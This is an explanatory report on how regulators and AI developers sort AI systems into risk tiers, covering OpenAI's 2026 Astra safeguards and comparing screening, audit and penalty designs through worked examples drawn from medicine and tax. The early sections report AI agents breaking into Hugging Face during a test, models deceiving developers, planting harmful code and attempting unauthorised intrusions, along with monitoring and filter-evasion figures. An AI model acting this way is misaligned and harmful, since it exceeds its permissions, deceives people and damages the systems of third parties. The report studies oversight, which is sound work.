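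An earlier incident had exposed a weakness in the tiers. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The framework's special protections during development did not cover the models involved, because Astra was not among them and OpenAI had rated no other model Critical. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for public products would have prevented the break-in, but the test ran without them.

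OpenAI responded by requiring more protection regardless of a model's formal tier. It paused some training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. This applies the 2025 precautionary rule to individual events inside the laboratory.

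In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to an Associated Press report in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

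GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because of poor results on alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. The High and Critical levels measure what a model is able to do rather than what it tends to do. The original Astra was rated Critical, but OpenAI released it because the company judged the safeguards sufficient. A screen that measured only ability could have put both models in the same tier and missed the difference between them.

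OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI eventually aims to produce safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make them as rigorous for AI because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly at each stage.

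This would change the default more than the precaution of 2025 did. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI asked whether they could rule out a particular danger and added safeguards when they could not. Under a safety case, training stops unless the developer can make a positive argument for continuing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, use inside the company and public release, and said that stricter requirements were slowing releases. The day before, the company had published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model to come out.

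### What precaution costs harmless users

Most people who use a frontier model do not intend to attack anything, so almost all false alarms affect legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity, but it did not give a false alarm rate. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface stop altogether.

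In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested narrower safeguards, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The filters cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The refusal rate for ordinary requests was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filters, a difference that could be due to chance, and running the model took about 24 per cent more compute. If the difference was real, a million harmless conversations would produce 3,800 extra refusals. That many refusals seems reasonable if the filters make a biological weapon much harder to build, but less reasonable if the model could not have helped anyone build one.

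Cybersecurity is more difficult because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Both must find an unknown flaw before they can fix or exploit it. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced abilities, and expected this to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Each week of restricted access may protect some systems from attack but leave flaws in others that defenders could have fixed. No published figures show which effect was larger.

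OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors, and says that the new security work caused great cost and delay. It moved safety research to the protected environments first, which reduced the risk that over-tiering would delay the work meant to make models safer.

Restricting particular requests or accounts can reduce the burden of a high tier without moving the model to a lower one. OpenAI already refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and plans to widen access for defenders. But this adds another screen, with its own errors. A security researcher at a small company may look riskier than one at a large firm only because OpenAI knows less about them.

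### Developers as their own judges

The companies that bear the cost of these safeguards also design the tests, choose the thresholds and decide what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

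Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make that decision. A developer loses customers when it delays, and a rival may use the time to overtake it. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving responsibly, he writes, companies further behind have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns.

OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the view that companies will always choose the lower tier. The company gave up a release planned for the following month and announced this the day before its annual developer conference. But outsiders learned of the poor test results because OpenAI chose to disclose them. They cannot tell from the number of models companies hold back how many others should have been held back. Regulators have the same problem when they inspect only flagged systems.

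Outside tests of the first Astra model give a better reason for concern. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one OpenAI test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time when given very hard tasks, while Astra never did. Jackson reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute later found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered harmful code to their projects. Both findings can be correct because the scenarios differed, but a regulator with only OpenAI's results would have had a much more favourable picture of Astra.

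Governments have begun to intervene, but not yet through a regular system of approval. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. This put someone outside the company in a position to slow a release, but such a request gives other developers little idea of what result would trigger another.

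The compute laws add a more predictable check. California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its published governance framework. OpenAI (2026) published its framework in May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. However, the developer writes the capability thresholds in its own framework, so a company that set them too high could comply fully and leave a dangerous model in the lower tier.

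## Screening designs compared on one example

To catch its first screen's mistakes, an overseer can add a second check, screen again later, listen to complaints or audit some cases at random. The example of the regulator with 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which need intensive oversight, shows how these options compare. If the screens make mistakes independently, screening the cleared systems a second time leaves the fewest dangerous ones in the lower tier. But a second screen often repeats the first one's mistakes, and evidence from other sources is then more valuable.

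### Five designs

The regulator's questionnaire has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose the regulator can also order a full check, in which an inspector spends several days testing a system, and that this check has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Assume for now that the two screens' errors are independent, so a dangerous system that passes the first screen is no more likely than any other dangerous system to pass the second.

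The losses in the table use the earlier values of €900,000 for each miss and €50,000 for each needless placement in the higher tier. They leave out the cost of the extra work shown in the last column.

| Design | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems in the higher tier | Loss | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 20 | 90 | €22.5m | None |
| One screen, then a full check of flagged systems | 28 | 4.5 | €25.4m | 170 full checks |
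| A lenient screen (0.95, 0.70), then the same full check | 14.5 | 13.5 | €13.7m | 365 full checks |
| One screen, then a second screen of everything not flagged | 4 | 171 | €12.2m | 830 quick screens |
| One screen, plus complaints and incident reports that reveal half the misses | 10 | 90 | €13.5m | Investigating the reports |

The full check removes nearly all the needless oversight, but it also clears 8 of the 80 dangerous systems that the questionnaire had caught. As with nominations for gifted programmes, an added screening stage can only reduce the number of cases caught. Even if the checks were free, the regulator would be worse off, because it would miss 8 dangerous systems to spare 85.5 harmless ones. The trade would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about 11 times as bad as a needless placement, and in this example it is 18 times as bad.

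A lenient first screen makes the same check much more useful. It passes on 95 dangerous systems and 270 harmless ones, and the check then clears 9.5 of the dangerous ones and 256.5 of the harmless ones. Before the cost of the checks, this saves €8.8 million compared with the single screen, so it is worth doing if a full check costs less than about €24,000. The design requires 365 checks, so an inspectorate with staff for only 170 could not use it.

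The second screen of cleared systems catches 16 of the 20 misses and adds 81 false alarms. It does best in this table because a quick questionnaire is cheap and a miss is expensive. If needless oversight cost €200,000 per system instead of €50,000, the 81 extra false alarms would cost €16.2 million, more than the €14.4 million saved by catching the 16 dangerous systems.

The regulator could also put a full check after both screens. It would then miss 13.6 dangerous systems and wrongly place about 9 harmless ones, using 267 full checks instead of the lenient design's 365.

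### When the second screen repeats the first one's mistakes

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often assume that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers seldom report how far one test's results depend on another's. The assumption is doubtful when a provider answers the same question twice, because a provider that misunderstood it in January will probably misunderstand it again in June.

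The correlation between two screens' results on dangerous systems, r, measures this. If both screens have a sensitivity of s,

share missed by both = (1 − s)² + r × s(1 − s).

With s at 0.80, the second screen leaves 4 + 16r of the 100 dangerous systems undetected. That is 4 when r is 0, 12 when r is 0.5, and 20 when r is 1, where the second screen detects no additional dangerous systems.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. Counting a patient as positive after either test left sensitivity at 90 per cent, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. If the errors had been independent, sensitivity would have risen to 99 per cent. The second test also falsely flagged another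 48 patients.

The correlation between the two tests was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among the others. If the regulator's questionnaire showed the same correlations, the second screen would leave about 15 systems missed instead of 4 and add about 42 false alarms instead of 81. Ten cancers are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, so these figures only illustrate the effect a plausible correlation could have.

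Correlation affects the designs with a full check differently. The next table assumes a modest correlation of 0.25 among both dangerous and harmless systems.

| Design | Missed, independent errors | Missed, correlated errors | Needless oversight, independent errors | Needless oversight, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, then a full check | 28 | 25 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Lenient screen, then a full check | 14.5 | 13 | 13.5 | 36 |
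| Second screen of everything not flagged | 4 | 8 | 171 | 151 |

When the full check and the questionnaire tend to misjudge the same systems, the full check wrongly clears fewer of the dangerous systems the questionnaire caught. But it also correctly clears fewer of the harmless systems the questionnaire flagged, which is what it was meant to do. At this correlation, the lenient screen with a full check has a slightly lower loss than the second screen (€13.4 million against €14.7 million), before counting the cost of the 365 checks.

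Using a different method for the second screen should make the two screens' errors less correlated, but nominally different methods can still share a weakness. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

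Voting does not necessarily fix this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but nobody could tell in advance which one. Nor is that figure very encouraging, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 99 per cent of the time. A regulator that asked several models to classify a system, as the study of German start-ups did, should therefore not count each agreeing model as separate evidence.

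### How long a miss lasts

The tables count misses at one moment, but the harm from a missed system also depends on how long it stays in the lower tier. If the regulator screens cleared systems again at regular intervals, and each screen has the same independent chance of catching a dangerous one,

average time to detection = interval between screens / sensitivity.

With a sensitivity of 0.80, finding a missed system takes 1.25 further screens on average. That is 15 months if the regulator screens every year and 3.75 months if it screens every quarter. In total, the 20 missed systems operate unsupervised for 25 years under annual screening and a little over 6 years under quarterly screening.

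Correlated errors lengthen the average wait before a misclassified system is caught. If a system that the questionnaire has misclassified once has only a 40 per cent chance of being caught at each later screening, the average waits double to 30 months and 7.5 months. A system that the questionnaire misclassifies every time stays in the lower tier however often the regulator repeats the screening.

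Frequent screening also produces more false alarms. If errors are independent, a yearly screen would wrongly flag 81 of the 810 harmless systems that the first screen had cleared, and four quarterly screens would wrongly flag about 279. Sending flagged systems to a full check before moving them would cut the 279 to about 16 but require more than 300 full checks a year.

A system can also become dangerous after it is first placed in the correct tier, because its developer changes it or a customer finds a new use for it. If the change comes at a random time, yearly screening detects it after 9 months on average and quarterly screening after 2.25 months. Requiring a new assessment whenever a system changes significantly would be faster, but the provider would have to recognise the change and report it, so regular screening serves as a backstop for changes that providers overlook.

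The best screening interval depends on how fast harm builds up. The American reading trial screened pupils every eight weeks because a first-grader can lose much of a school year by waiting. Quarterly questionnaires about software that rarely changes and affects few people would mostly produce paperwork.

### What a random audit can tell the regulator

Suppose the regulator picks 83 of the 830 cleared systems at random and gives each one a thorough audit that never errs. On average, the audits will find 2 of the 20 dangerous systems. Their purpose is to estimate how many dangerous systems the screen missed. They are an inefficient way to catch those systems, since finding each one takes about 41 audits.

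If the audit finds exactly two misses, the best estimate is 20 among the 830. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 67 misses, which puts the questionnaire's sensitivity between 54 and 96 per cent. The audit also has a 12 per cent chance of finding nothing, which a regulator could easily take as proof that its screen works.

If the regulator audited 415 systems, half of those cleared, and found ten misses, the interval for the total would narrow to between 13 and 31. A cheaper option is to audit 83 systems every year and combine the results, provided that the questionnaire and the kinds of system stay much the same. The regulator could also audit more of the systems that only just passed, as long as every cleared system has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the estimate accounts for the differences.

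Even the small audit can help rule out a very high miss rate. If the questionnaire missed half of all dangerous systems, about 80 would be in the lower tier and the audit would find around eight. Finding two would be good evidence that the questionnaire misses fewer than half.

### What random audits have found in tax

Tax authorities have the same problem, since companies report their own profits and inspectors mostly visit those that look suspicious. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, therefore audits a few hundred small companies a year at random. The results suggest that HMRC finds very little of what goes wrong when it relies on its ordinary inspections.

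According to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026), 55 per cent of small businesses' corporation tax returns for 2022–23 declared too little tax. HMRC's scaled-up estimate of the under-declared tax is £14.8 billion, of which its compliance work recovered about £0.1 billion. HMRC puts the current shortfall at 44.6 per cent of the corporation tax small businesses owe, compared with 4.3 per cent for large ones, although it estimates the two by different methods.

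The trend is harder to interpret. Only 20 per cent of returns declared too little in 2018–19, but HMRC has since improved how it carries out and records its checks, and it cannot separate the effect of better measurement from a real change in behaviour. An AI regulator that improved its audits would probably also see its measured miss rate rise, and might be blamed for a problem it had only just uncovered.

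The sample is also very small. Neidle (2026), in *Cash is our preferred method of payment*, points out that HMRC audits about 330 of roughly two million companies. That is enough to estimate the share of incorrect returns to within about five percentage points, but much too few to estimate the shortfall reliably, because a handful of companies owe far more than the rest. HMRC's central estimate of the shortfall is £17.3 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of £10.9 billion to £28.3 billion. AI audits would probably have the same difficulty, because one badly misclassified system could do more harm than all the others together.

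Other countries audit more than the UK does. Canada, for example, bases its estimate on 4,500 audits, according to TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026). The report also notes that HMRC's sample is too small to show which kinds of business or behaviour are responsible, although the government is already funding particular remedies, such as investigations of vape shops and barbers.

Audits also take time to complete. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) shows that the estimate of all unpaid tax for 2022–23 has risen from 4.8 per cent of the tax due, as first published in 2024, to 6.6 per cent. HMRC attributes such revisions to better data and methods as well as newer information.

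Random selection does not help if the auditor misses the problem. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) lists several reasons for this, including inexperienced auditors, taxpayers who hide things, and income that no third party has reported. To allow for what auditors miss, HMRC multiplied the under-declared corporation tax it found in small companies by 1.376. It took the multiplier from American research using data from the late 1970s and early 1980s. HMRC's own range ran from 1, meaning that auditors miss nothing, to 1.859.

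The American correction is larger. GAO reports that adjusting for what examiners failed to detect raised estimated tax losses through individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. This statistical adjustment therefore accounts for nearly half of the final figure.

Random audits do worst against people who can afford to hide their income well. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) compared American random audits with enforcement campaigns that had exposed hidden income, and found that the audits missed sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. An earlier version (Guyton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the top 1 per cent of earners failed to report more than 20 per cent of their true income, and that 6 percentage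 points of this was sophisticated evasion that the audits had missed.

HMRC can draw its sample only from companies it knows about. Neidle quotes someone at a tax-filing service who found that a significant number of new customers had been trading while telling HMRC, sometimes for years, that they were dormant. An audit of the EU's registered exemptions would likewise miss systems that were never registered. To find those, a regulator would have to sample from another list, such as school or hospital purchasing records.

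### Duties that apply in every tier

A missed system is easier to find if the lower tier still has some duties, as it does in Canada. A regulator trying to limit the harm from its own mistakes would want at least these four duties for all 1,000 systems:

- The provider lists the system in a public register, so that auditors have something to sample from.
- It keeps records of what the system did, so that an investigator can reconstruct a failure.
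- The organisation using the system tells the people affected, so that they know what to complain about.
- Both report serious incidents to the regulator.

Incident reporting matters most because it does not depend on the original risk assessment. Incident reports describe what a system did, so they are less likely to contain the same mistakes as questionnaire answers about what it might do. The EU's AI Act lacks this independent check for systems whose providers claim an exemption.

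If these duties cost €1,000 a year for each of the 830 cleared systems, the total is €830,000 a year, nearly all of it paid by providers of the 810 harmless systems that were correctly placed. If the reports reveal ten of the 20 missed systems early, they prevent up to €9 million of harm, or €4.5 million if each report comes only after half of the preventable harm has been done. Finding a single system early would just about cover the cost.

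At €10,000 per system, however, the duties would cost €8.3 million and probably do more harm than good. The lower tier would start to become a second higher tier. Requiring a short form and a telephone number for every system is easy to justify, but requiring a yearly outside audit is not. The regulator also needs staff to read the reports, just as the Florida school district needed psychologists to follow up its classroom test.

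Some harms, such as software wrongly leaving a pupil without reading support, never produce an incident to report. Complaints come mostly from people who know their rights, as do requests for evaluations in Texas. The estimate that reports reveal half of all misses is therefore probably too high for systems that make small, scattered errors and too low for systems that fail visibly.

Duties that apply to everyone also need enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers and city agencies that use certain automated hiring tools to carry out and publish an audit for racial and gender bias, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The rule applies whatever level of risk the employer would have assigned to the tool, but an employer can still decide that its tool isn't covered. For the city's own systems, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*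 (2026) reports that state auditors were concerned about relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A register built from these reports can leave out systems that nobody thought of as AI.

### Honest mistakes and false answers

All the designs so far assume that providers don't cause errors deliberately. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 dangerous systems belong to providers who answer every questionnaire falsely, while the screens work as before on the other 90.

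| Design | Missed if everyone answers honestly | Missed if ten providers lie |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 20 | 28 |
| Lenient screen, then a full check | 14.5 | 23 |
| Second screen of everything not flagged | 4 | 13.6 |

The second screen still catches most of the honest mistakes, but none of the ten lies. Lowering the cut score would not catch the lies, because a provider who knows the questions can give answers that score well below any cut. Precautionary assignment of the kind Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 would not catch them either, because it works only if whoever assigns the tier admits to being in doubt. The full check might have exposed the lies, but those systems never receive it.

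Clearer questions, worked examples and repeated screening therefore mainly help with honest errors. To detect deliberate under-declaration, a regulator needs evidence that the provider does not control, such as customers' records, reports from employees, complaints, and audits in which inspectors test the system themselves. Random selection for audits is particularly useful because providers cannot lower their chance of being picked by changing their answers.

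Audits can also deter false answers if the penalty is large enough. With a 10 per cent chance of an audit that always finds the truth, lying stops being cheaper on average when the penalty is at least nine times the cost of the higher tier, or €450,000 if that tier costs €50,000. If half of the liars could fool the auditor, the penalty would have to be at least 19 times the cost, or €950,000. The reading-software company's maximum EU fine of €60,000 is far below either figure, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the threat of losing customers. HMRC's random audits reach only about one small company in 6,000 each year, so they help measure evasion but do little to deter it.

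Heavy penalties have a drawback when most errors are honest. HMRC attributes 35 per cent of Britain's unpaid tax to carelessness, 16 per cent to error and only 12 per cent to evasion, though such a breakdown requires guessing at people's motives. If AI providers are similar, a regulator that fined every wrong classification would mostly punish providers for being confused, and would discourage them from reporting mistakes they found themselves. The regulator could instead let providers correct a tier without a fine until they are selected for an audit, and keep the large penalties for those who knowingly gave false answers.
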